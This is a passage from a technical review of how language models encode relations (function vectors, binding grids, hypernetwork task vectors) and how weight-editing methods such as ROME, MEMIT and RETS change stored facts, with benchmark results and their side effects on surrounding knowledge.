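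They then improved the vectors by training them on 1,000 new pictures, shown without examples, to make the right answers more probable. This training changed only the numbers in each relation's vector and kept the model's weights frozen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from OpenFlamingo and the newer Qwen3-VL, each with about 4 billion parameters. The first three rows use ten objects that did not appear in the pictures used to make or train the vectors.

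| Test and method | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, four examples in the prompt | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| New objects, extracted vector | 11.0 | 23.3 |
| New objects, trained vector | 13.6 | 72.2 |
| Diagonal relations, four examples in the prompt | 8.1 | 28.7 |
| Diagonal relations, combined vector | 16.8 | 45.1 |

Guessing among the five other objects in a picture would be right 20% of the time, so the vector extracted from Qwen3-VL did barely better than chance. Its score is weak evidence that the model forms a usable state for "above" when it sees examples. The 72.2% shows that the frozen weights could already identify which object is above another, whatever the objects, once training had found the right input.

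The last two rows concern relations such as "above and to the left of", for which there was no vector. Fu and colleagues built one from a single example picture, in which an object $x$ stands in the new relation to an object $y$. They inserted each of the four basic vectors in turn and noted the probability that the model named $y$. Those probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, became the weights of a sum:

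$$v_{\text{new}} = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y \mid x, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y \mid x, v_{t'})}$$

If the vectors for "above" and "left of" each gave $y$ a probability of 0.4, and the other two gave it 0.1 each, the new vector would be mostly an equal mixture of the first two. The model then received this vector with a different picture and no examples. The combined vectors beat four-example prompts in both models, but the comparison was uneven because the basic vectors already drew on thousands of other pictures. The method always needs one example to set the mixing weights.

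Diagonal relations suit vector addition because an object diagonally up and to the left of another is both above it and to its left. Many other relations combine in sequence. Someone's mother's father and father's mother are different people, but adding the vectors for "mother of" and "father of" gives the same sum in either order. Addition alone therefore cannot represent which relation to apply first.

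### The same relation in different formats

A vector that represented only a relation would be the same whatever the prompt's format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonym, translation, and cause and effect. They presented each in English question-and-answer pairs, in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B.

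Opiełka and colleagues gave a model examples of antonyms followed by examples of French translation, then the word "salty". With no vector inserted, the model tended to translate. Inserting an antonym vector taken from English pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector taken from French pairs made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The last vector had evidently carried over the layout of its source along with, or instead of, the relation.

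Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads by a different criterion. They compared each head's outputs across every pair of prompts and kept the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. The sums of these heads' outputs, which they call concept vectors, raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points from the three sources. The top ten heads by each criterion had at most one head in common in any of the four models.

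However, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they can strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates but cannot introduce one. In these models, the state that best matches a relation's meaning differs from the one that makes the model apply it. Opiełka and colleagues do not know whether these two states interact. The heads behind concept vectors might detect the relation and pass it on, or they might be a spare mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary prompts.

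Some relations may have no format-independent vector. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found stable vectors for antonym and category but none for "previous" and "next". The models seemed to tie those two relations to particular lists, such as the alphabet or the days of the week.

### Relations stated in a text

Function vectors encode which relation to apply, but when a text states new instances of several relations, the model must also track which entities each relation connects. For example, a text might say that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To say where Jose lives, the model must link Berlin to both Jose and the relation "lives in". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that two models with 8 billion parameters do this with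 something like a grid.

Dai and colleagues numbered the entities and relations in order of appearance, so Phoenix belongs to entity 1 and relation 1, Perm to entity 1 and relation 2, and Berlin to entity 2 and relation 2. They then took each place name's activation vector from a middle layer and used a form of linear regression to predict the name's entity and relation numbers. Between two and five directions in the activation space were enough to predict both almost perfectly. When they plotted the vectors along the two main directions, the names formed a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

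A regression can find a pattern that the model never uses, so Dai and colleagues disturbed the grid to see whether the answers changed. They asked for answers by analogy ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?") so that the model could not just match the question's words to the text. Pushing the vectors along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, but pushing them along random directions had almost no effect.

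They also moved vectors from one cell towards another. For example, the answer to "like Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?" is Austin. Shifting the vector for "Phoenix" in the question from relation 1 to relation 2 should turn it into a question about where Jose lives. These shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer expected for the new cell. Shifting the entity number of the person in the question had the same effect.

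This comes close to the kind of binding that Doumas and colleagues require. A city's name still refers to the same city when its position on the grid changes, and the same relation number serves for every entity. But "relation 2" is largely a place in a sequence, with no fixed meaning such as "lives in", and in another text it might stand for "works as". Meaning has some influence, since jobs a person liked and jobs they disliked fell into separate groups on the grid. Still, the grid mostly records which items go together and leaves the content of the relation to be represented elsewhere.

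Dai and colleagues suggest that the grids for different subject areas are shifted copies of one another. A grid fitted to one area often predicted the numbers in another poorly, and predictions improved after they shifted the vectors. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, using examples whose cell was already known, and this would improve predictions even if the two grids had little in common. Their texts were also machine-generated and tidy, so it is unclear how well the grid holds for ordinary writing.

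### A task vector that sets another network's weights

Researchers found all these states in models that already existed. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, instead built a network around such a state. Their system has a task network that does the work, and a second network, called a hypernetwork, that sets the task network's weights. The hypernetwork's input is a task vector, which the system computes from examples or from a short description. If $z$ is the task vector, $H$ the hypernetwork and $T$ the task network, then

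$$\text{output} = T(H(z), \text{input}).$$

Since a task is now a pattern of activation, a network can take it as input. Lampinen and McClelland call an operation that turns one task into another a meta-mapping. Switching from winning to losing is one example. It has a vector $m$ of its own, and the same two networks carry it out:

$$z_{\text{lose}} = T(H(m), z_{\text{win}}).$$

The system played five simple card games, in which a player receives two cards and places a bet. Each game had eight variations, some of which rewarded losing. Lampinen and McClelland trained it on 36 of the 40 variations and left out every losing version of a poker-like game. It learned the switch to losing from the other four games and applied it to its vector for that game. With the weights generated from the new vector, it earned 85% of the best possible score at losing, without any practice. Nineteen people who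 had learned only the winning version also adapted when told to lose, and scored about 64% of the best possible score before and after the switch.

In another test, an agent moving around a small room had always gained points for red objects and lost them for blue ones. After a meta-mapping that swapped the good and bad colours, it achieved 88% of the optimal score when it had to pick up blue objects and 72% when it had to push them off the board, though results varied widely between runs. A network given only a verbal description of the swapped task scored −93% and −80%, which means it mostly kept pursuing red.

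Lampinen and McClelland also prove that adding a fixed vector to the task vector would not be enough. For example, swapping colours twice changes nothing, so the added vector would have to be zero, as with antonyms. A meta-mapping can do more than the arithmetic on function vectors because it is a nonlinear network.

Task vectors also let a network learn new tasks without interfering with old ones. In a test with polynomials, Lampinen and McClelland froze all the weights and adjusted only the vectors for new tasks. Performance on older tasks could not get worse, because neither the weights nor those tasks' vectors had changed. Starting from the vector that a meta-mapping produced, instead of the average of all known task vectors, cut the total error during learning to about an eighth. However, a new vector can only produce behaviour that the hypernetwork can generate.

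McClelland regards the task vector as a more explicit description of the knowledge in the task network's weights, and presents this work as a step towards the redescription that Karmiloff-Smith had found missing from his networks. But she held that learners redescribe their knowledge on their own initiative. Here, he writes, the active part "is being carried out by Andrew" Lampinen, who chose which pairs of tasks would teach the network to switch from winning to losing. In her account, children also master a task before they recode it, whereas this network has to pass every task through a vector from the start of training.

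Ordinary transformers may contain something similar without being designed to. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* shows that a transformer's attention can be written as a hypernetwork controlled by a short code. In the models tested, the code predicted which subtasks a network was performing, even in combinations absent from its training.

### How explicit these states are

Of the four questions about explicitness, relation vectors do best on reuse with new fillers. A "capital of" state taken from a prompt about Italy also works for France, and a trained vector for "above" works for objects it wasn't trained on. However, the "capital of" state works only for countries whose capital the model has already stored.

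The relation can be partly read out. Dai and colleagues gave a model texts about a nurse and a CEO, one male and one female, and used the grid to identify which of them the word "female" described. They were right 94% of the time, even when the answer went against the stereotype. The stricter requirement, that any part of a fact should retrieve the rest, is harder to meet. A function vector represents a mapping from inputs to outputs, so getting from Paris to France requires a different vector than getting from France to Paris.

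Meta-mappings are the clearest case of one relation operating on another, because they take a whole task as their argument. The examples from language models are weaker. Adding function vectors works for some tasks, but a sum cannot represent the order of its terms. Dai and colleagues leave open what happens on the grid when an item changes roles. For example, if Sean lives in Perm and Perm lies on the Kama, Perm is first the answer to a question about Sean and then an entity with a relation of its own. A model must handle this change of role to understand nested statements.

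In a test with polynomials, Lampinen and McClelland could adjust the stored vector for a new task without affecting older tasks. A language model instead computes its state for "capital of" afresh from each prompt, so any change an engineer makes to that state disappears when the run ends. Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method modifies no weights, but this also means that the next prompt is processed by the unchanged model.

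Inserting the vector does not change the stored relation, even during the run. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references in a computer program, which let one part of the program call a function defined elsewhere. Swapping one reference for another changes which function runs but does not rewrite any function. An engineer could therefore make a model answer questions about currencies with capitals, or perhaps treat "capital" as "largest city" for every country at once, by inserting the right vector in every run that called for it. But if the engineer applies the country–capital vector to France, the model still answers Paris, because the vector contains nothing specific to France and the association it calls up is stored in the weights.

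## Rewriting a stored fact or relation by changing weights

To make a model name Lyon as the capital of France in every later conversation, an engineer has to change its weights. The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, find the layer where the model recalls the fact and change that layer's weights by a computed amount. These methods are good at replacing one answer with another, but may leave the model's knowledge of capitals largely unchanged.

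### How ROME and MEMIT edit facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and later methods of this kind build on it. To find which layer to edit, they used the noise-and-restore procedure that Wang and colleagues later applied to relation vectors, but they added the noise to the subject. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from feed-forward layers, and little came from attention.

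ROME therefore edits the second matrix of one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model, and treats that matrix as the kind of memory Kohonen described. The key is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes the last token of "France". ROME averages this vector over 50 short random texts that end in "France" to minimize the influence of the preceding words.

Next, ROME searches for a value. It tries out different output vectors $z$ at that position, without changing any weights, and looks for the one that minimises

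$$-\log P_z(\text{Lyon} \mid \text{“The capital of France is”}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid \text{“France is a”}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{“France is a”})\big).$$

The first term is small when the model predicts Lyon. The second grows if the model's continuation of "France is a" changes, so it discourages changes to the model's representation of what France is. Finally, ROME writes the key and value into the matrix using the least-squares update described earlier for a single matrix memory.

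*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT finds the vector that the subject's last token should have at the highest of these layers. It then updates the layers from the lowest up, and each supplies about an equal share of the change. Every update alters the input to the layers above, so MEMIT recomputes the keys at each step. It also drops ROME's requirement that the edited layer output the new value exactly, and instead minimises the total error over old and new associations. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME, whose edits were made one after another.

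Researchers still use both methods. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested them on recent models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements. Newer methods often change one part of the procedure. AlphaEdit restricts the directions in which an update can move the weights. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) edits low and high layers together.

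### What the usual scores measure

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. They used three scores that have since become standard:

- **Efficacy** is how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- **Paraphrase** is the same measure for other wordings of the prompt.
- **Neighbourhood**, a form of what researchers call locality or specificity, is how often the model still prefers the old answer for similar subjects for which that answer is true.

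In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrase and 75.4% on neighbourhood, slightly below the unedited model's neighbourhood score of 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100% on efficacy but lowered the neighbourhood score to 40.4%.

These scores are lenient because they compare only two answers. An edit counts as a success if the model rates Lyon as more likely than Paris, even if it would name a third city. The neighbourhood score also covers only other subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics, but this check cannot detect damage to other facts about Curie.

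### A key without a relation

Curie's other facts are at risk because of how ROME computes its key. These language models process text from left to right, so the vector at "France" cannot depend on later words. "France's capital is" and "France's official language is" therefore produce the same key in ROME, whereas their keys in the four-fact example overlapped by 0.5 because each also contained its relation. Only the value can make the ROME edit specific to capitals.

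Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, tested how an edit affects the subject's other relations by adding questions about them to CounterFact. After they used ROME to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. Their own method, RETS, edits a later layer at the last token of the relation, such as the final "of" in "Messi is a native speaker of", where the vector can draw on both the subject and the relation. RETS also adds a constraint that protects other subjects. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL in per cent.

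| Method | New answer | Paraphrase | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100 |
| ROME | 100 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 100 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

(The 100 in the top row is there by construction, since the added questions use the unedited model's own answers.)

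This matches the pattern in the matrix memory, where an edit spread to facts that shared an entity or a relation. An edit keyed to the subject mostly disturbs the subject's other relations, while an edit at the relation's last token mostly disturbs other subjects unless a constraint prevents this. RETS gives the more even result, but it loses about 25 points on paraphrases.

The problem persists in newer models. Ye and colleagues asked three models edited with MEMIT about other relations of the edited subject. In 70–75% of cases, the models gave the newly written object a higher probability than the correct answer. When the questions were about the same relation but different subjects, this happened in 18–21% of cases.

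### Editing the relation instead of the object

In 2021, Parag Agrawal went from being Twitter's chief technology officer to its chief executive. The subject (Agrawal) and object (Twitter) of the fact stayed the same while the relation between them changed, so it seems natural to edit the relation. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether editing the relation works as well as editing the object.

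To make Manila the twin city of Lyon, an editor can change the object, so that the model answers "What is the twin city of Lyon?" with "Manila", or change the relation, so that it completes "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city". Both edits concern the same triple, so one might expect either to fix both answers. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results from using ROME on GPT-J. A gap is the probability of the wanted answer minus the probability of its rival, in percentage points. The average gaps come from their earlier report, *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023).

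| Part edited | Object question: wanted answer ahead | Average gap | Relation question: wanted answer ahead | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.99% | 99.5 | 91.4% | 0.1 |
| Relation | 31.0% | −3.8 | 100% | 98.5 |

Editing the relation did not reliably change the object. Without an edit, GPT-J gives the false object a higher probability than the true one in about 16% of CounterFact cases, and the relation edit raised this only to 31%.

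The score in the other direction was 91.4%, but the wanted relation was ahead by an average of only 0.1 points. The test also seems easy to pass. In GPT-2 XL, an editor called Knowledge Neurons scored 83% on the relation question even though it changed the object in only 30% of cases. So there is little evidence that the edit carried over in either direction.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. They report that adding noise to the relation words pointed to middle and upper attention layers as well as feed-forward layers. But the failed transfer can be explained without separate stores for entities and relations. A model may store the route from Lyon to Manila and the route from the pair to "twin city" as separate entries, as it seems to store the two directions of a fact in the reversal curse. Changing one entry then need not change the other.

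This kind of edit changes which relation the model outputs for one pair, but not the relation as a whole, so "twin city" keeps its meaning for every other pair.

Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, edited a model's answers to questions about how two things in a sentence are related, computing the key from the word "relation". Nearly every edit succeeded when the question was worded exactly as it was during editing. On paraphrases, success rose only from 39.3% before the edits to 41.1% after them, so the new answers depended almost entirely on the wording used for editing.

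No one seems to have repeated Wei and colleagues' comparison on current models, so it rests on two models from 2019 and 2021. RETS comes closest to a constructive reply. It moves the edit to the relation's position, which helps protect the subject's other facts, but it still writes a new object for one subject.

### Whether the consequences follow

If a model is edited so that Lyon is the capital of France, the rivers flowing through the French capital should become the Rhône and the Saône instead of the Seine. MQuAKE, a 2023 test by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, checks for such consequences with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two or more facts. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested a wider range of ripple effects, including logical ones. For example, a person who gains a father may also gain a sister. Both groups found that the editing methods of the time could replace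 a fact but generally failed to update the facts that followed from it.

One possible reason is that ROME searches for a value vector that makes the model output "Lyon", and later layers may not be able to use that vector to look up Lyon's river. The edited model may then answer "Lyon" when asked about the river. Ye and colleagues observed such errors when they gave edited models multi-hop questions as sentences to complete. After ROME edits, three models ranked the edited object above the correct answer in 30–41% of cases, compared with 5–14% before editing.

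The same models did much better when Ye and colleagues asked the questions in an ordinary chat. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for agreement with the edited fact and its consequences. The table shows the averages, rescaled to 0–100.

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
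| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies got full marks and 24.2% got zero. In 81% of the correct replies, the model worked through the facts in order. It would first write that the capital of France is Lyon, then answer a separate question about Lyon. The edit has to work only for the first step, in wording close to the editor's, and the model's existing knowledge supplies the rest.

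This helps anyone who wants to use an edited model, but it is weaker evidence that the stored knowledge has changed. The model derives the consequence again each time it reasons through the edited fact, and it can answer some questions without using that fact. Asked which country's capital contains the Louvre, a model might reason from the Louvre to Paris and from Paris to France. The edit does not change the step from Paris to France because, as Meng and colleagues note, ROME's edits work in only one direction. The multi-hop questions that Ye and colleagues describe all start from the edited subject, so they do not test this case.

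### What an edit leaves undecided

Ye and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the consequences of an edit are hard to write into the weights. The edit request specifies only that the model should complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". Infinitely many models meet that condition but differ in their other outputs. One might use the new capital in every relevant answer, while another answers "Lyon" whenever France comes up. The editor's design determines which model it produces, and this includes the choice of layer and details that nobody intended to affect the result.

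One such detail is the step size in the search for a value. Many methods use 0.5, a large step size inherited from ROME and MEMIT. Ye and colleagues found that it pushes the vectors far outside their normal range, and that a later rescaling only partly corrects this. Simply reducing the step size to 0.01 gave better results on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which uses three sets of constraints meant to prevent the same overfitting.

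Sometimes it is unclear what else should change after an edit. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A career in medicine implies that something about his achievements should change, but not that he invented a vaccine. False facts like those in CounterFact often have no complete list of correct consequences to compare the model's output with.

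Ye and colleagues see three ways to make edits generalise directly. One is to train on the consequences of an edit as well, which is resource-intensive. Another is to design the editor around a better account of how models recall facts, but this approach has been unreliable. The third is to train a second network to propose good updates, which requires examples of well-edited models that nobody has yet. They recommend relying on the model's own reasoning instead. This works only if the edited fact and the facts it combines with are each correct, and the edit doesn't damage the model's ability to combine them.

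They also argue that stronger models benefit more, because MEMIT's scores rose with general ability across four models. The trend is modest. A model with only half a billion parameters scored about 47, compared with 61 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the four models differ in many ways besides reasoning ability.

### The same fact in different words

An edit is useful in chat only if the model recalls the new fact when a user asks for it, usually in different words from the editor's. Paraphrase scores above 90% suggest that rewording is a minor problem for single edits. It becomes a serious problem when someone changes several relations of one subject, which *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) calls same-subject editing.

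Suppose an editor updates both Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. Both facts have nearly the same key, but a matrix can return only one value for a key. MEMIT-Merge therefore searches for a single value that makes the model give both new answers. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, March 2026) reported that models edited in this way recalled the new facts in the edited wording but often failed when a user phrased the prompt as a question or instruction.

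They explain this by comparing two distances. Tolerance is how much random noise the edited value can take before the model starts to lose the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 92.9 for isolated edits but 23.3 for joint ones, because the different relations pull the value in directions almost at right angles, which leaves little room for a value that satisfies them all. Deviation is how far the edit's output shifts when the wording changes. It averaged 26.1, slightly more than the tolerance for joint edits.

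A small change in wording causes a large shift because of the matrix $C^{-1}$. This matrix protects other facts by steering the update towards directions that are rare in ordinary text, but it also magnifies small differences in those directions. For example, suppose that keys have two components whose mean squares in ordinary text are 1 and 0.01. The edited statement gives the key (1, 0.2) and a question gives the key (1, 0.1), so their cosine similarity is 0.995. The question would receive 98% of the edit's effect without $C^{-1}$, but it receives only 60% with it.

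When Liu and colleagues replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, the deviation fell to 17.4, within the tolerance. Their method, RoSE, combines this change with a search that averages over several wordings of each fact. When questions were phrased as instructions, efficacy in Qwen2.5-7B was 26.0% before editing, 50.5% with MEMIT, 63.8% with AlphaEdit, 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge and 86.7% with RoSE. Removing either part lowered RoSE's scores, which supports both halves of the explanation.

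Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the failure "deterministic". Under MEMIT-Merge, the average deviation exceeded the average tolerance, yet about three-quarters of the edits still worked. The tolerance is also for random noise, whereas a new wording shifts the output in a particular direction, which may do either more or less harm than noise.

A related weakness of editing by ordinary training is that the model can learn a fact but tie it to the text that came before it. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole passages and then asked about individual facts. Scores for matching the wording of the right answer were up to 56% lower for facts near the end of a passage than for those at the beginning. When the researchers put the preceding text, without the answer, before the question, the probability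 of the right answer almost recovered.

They also prove that this can happen in a simplified transformer after a single training step. If the model attends to both a relevant word and an incidental one, training associates the new answer with the combination of the two. When the incidental word is absent, the relevant word's old associations still determine the output.

Splitting the passages into sentences helped later facts a little but harmed earlier ones, perhaps because words such as "he" lost their referents. Paraphrasing the passages made recall worse throughout. This seems to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples make facts last longer, but a paraphrased passage may still present its facts in the same order, so each fact follows much the same material. Adding a training penalty did help. The penalty pushed the model to make the same prediction from the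 last few tokens as from the whole passage, and it reduced the dependence on context by 45%.

### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the idea that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing indicated that it was stored in each of several layers, and how well ROME edited it there. The correlation between the two was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

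Tracing also located many facts in layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, and the edits worked anyway. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other editors, models and measures of success. They then tried versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing, including one where the editor had to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing results predicted success in that version, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

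Meng and colleagues had offered evidence for the opposite view. Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits generalised best when made in the middle layers where tracing had shown the strongest effects. Both results can be true, because tracing may identify a range of layers that suits most edits without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

The 94.7% figure also needs care because ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer. The near-zero correlations within layers are the better evidence against using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

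People editing models now often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral*, for example, used a software toolkit's default layer. Wei and colleagues also object that tracing points to different parts of the model depending on whether the noise is added to the entity or the relation.

An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, partly because the layers' outputs add up, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the others. The edit can then make the model answer "Lyon" without removing "Paris" from wherever it is stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights, and these methods may be better understood as overriding a stored fact than as rewriting it.

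### Redefining a whole relation

An engineer might want "capital of" to mean "largest city of" for every country. In the closest existing experiment, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 300 facts of the same relation at once, and repeated this for each of 27 relations. MEMIT worked better than the alternatives on every relation, though some, such as the sport an athlete plays, were harder to change. But MEMIT was given a separate new object for each subject, and nothing in the procedure represented a rule linking them.

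An engineer could redefine "capital" as "largest city" in the same way, by listing every country whose largest city is not its capital. Each entry would have the problems of a single edit, including the risk to other facts about that country. Reverse questions, such as which country has Sydney as its capital, would need separate edits. Any country missing from the list would keep its old capital, and the model would presumably still define a capital as a seat of government. Making the edits one at a time would be worse because *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that long sequences of edits increasingly affect other facts.

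The alternative is to change what the model looks up when it reads "capital". A single change could work for every country if each country's vector already contains its largest city. Inserting relation vectors and exchanging offsets have had this kind of effect, but only temporarily or outside the model. A weight edit might make the change permanent. Its key would come from the word "capital", and its value would be the hidden state that normally follows "largest city".

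RETS shows that an edit at the relation's position can affect many subjects. Without its constraint, GPT-2 XL kept the right answer for other subjects only 35% of the time after an edit. But RETS writes one object into the weights, so the edit spreads the same answer across subjects, as if Lyon became the capital of every country. Redefining the relation would require writing a state that leads to a different answer for each subject.

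No published experiment seems to have done this. A convincing test would use some countries to make the edit and others to check it. The edited model should name Sydney as Australia's capital but still place the Australian parliament in Canberra, and its use of "capital letter" and "capital gains" should not change.

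## What an edit does to the knowledge around it

No weight-editing method tested so far can change a stored relation without disturbing the knowledge around it. The disturbance ranges from barely measurable to ruinous, and the usual tests miss much of it because they check only a few answers. It is less clear whether better methods would remove the damage or whether some of it is unavoidable in networks whose facts share structure.

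### A network trained on rings

The damage an edit does is hard to trace in a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's facts or of how they should fit together. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, therefore trained a small model on an invented world. They arranged the same 2,048 numbered entities in three rings, each in its own random order. Each ring defines eight relations, which link an entity to those one, two, three or four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. These relations constrain each other, so anyone who knows every entity's next clockwise neighbour can work out the other seven relations.

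A two-layer transformer trained on random walks around the rings recalled 94–99% of the facts. It did equally well on reversed facts that the researchers had left out of the training text. The reversal curse did not appear, perhaps because an entity's place in the ring determines the answer in both directions. The model also correctly answered 79–94% of questions that chained two relations in combinations it had not seen. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors for the entities, the vectors formed rings in the right order. Like the matching patterns of water and temperature words, this arrangement of vectors holds a relation, but here the whole arrangement is known.

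Nishi and colleagues then edited single facts. Some edits corrected an answer that the model had got wrong. Others replaced a right answer with a false one, at a distance of one to four places around the ring. To measure the effect on the arrangement, they computed the distance between every pair of entity vectors before and after the edit:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

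Each $D$ is the full table of distances, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of its squared entries. $R$ is zero if no distance changes.

The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points, for facts on a ring that were neither part of the edit nor explicitly protected from it. PMET is a later relative of MEMIT.

| Method | Correcting a wrong answer | False answer, distance 1 | False answer, distance 2 | False answer, distance 4 | R at distance 4 |
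|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −77.9 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −70.3 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −66.1 | 7.0 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −52.7 | 6.3 |

The rings are unrelated, so none of this loss follows logically from the edit. With ROME, the unrelated ring lost as much accuracy as the edited one. Even correcting a mistake with ROME lowered accuracy by about 22 points. In the plots, the ring stayed intact after the least harmful corrections and lost its shape after the most harmful ones, a change Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. Across these corrections, $R$ accounted for 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

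Nishi and colleagues conclude that the further the new answer is from the old one, the more an edit distorts the arrangement. That describes ROME well, with $R$ rising from 1.8 at distance one to 21.9, 26.5 and 28.7 at the next three distances. For the other methods, the pattern looks more like a threshold. MEMIT's $R$ jumps from 1.9 at distance one to 7.5 at distance two, then hardly changes.

The experiment also doesn't fully establish what causes the errors. A more distant answer needs a larger change to the weights, which could damage the arrangement and the answers separately. Nishi and colleagues consider the distance experiment compelling evidence that the distortion causes the errors, but they don't claim it is proof.

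The toy model is also far more fragile than a language model. It stores 49,152 facts in a network whose vectors have only 24 components. A single ROME edit in GPT-2 XL lowered the neighbourhood score by less than three points, so the table does not indicate how large the losses would be in real models.

### Months and cities in pretrained models

Llama 3 8B arranges the months of the year in a ring in its middle layers, so Nishi and colleagues could repeat the test on a pretrained model. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements, such as that the month eight months after January is August (it is September). In separate runs, the false answers were one, two or three months too early. The ring became more distorted as the error grew, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually fell. The ring in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer,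 became distorted in the same way.

These 36 statements covered every month, so together they contradicted the whole calendar. Learning them could reasonably change how the model orders the months. The drop in the general test score is better evidence of unwanted damage, because most of that test has nothing to do with calendars.

The test with cities is closer to ordinary editing. GPT-2 XL doesn't arrange places in a ring or tree, but in its vector space a city is nearer to some countries than to others. For each of 25 European cities, Nishi and colleagues used ROME to reassign the city to either the nearest or the farthest of the other countries. Edits to the farthest country distorted the arrangement about 15% more on average than edits to the nearest. This difference is small compared with the one in the rings, and they call the result preliminary.

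### Predicting which facts will change

In the matrix memory, the overlap of two keys determined how much editing one fact disturbed the other. If something similar holds in language models, the disturbance should be predictable before any edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested a simple predictor called CLaRE. For each of two facts, it takes the model's vector at the subject's last token, in the last layer that causal tracing links to factual recall. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Many of the study's prompts put the relation first, as in "The place of burial of Audrey Hepburn is", so the vector can reflect the relation as well as the subject.

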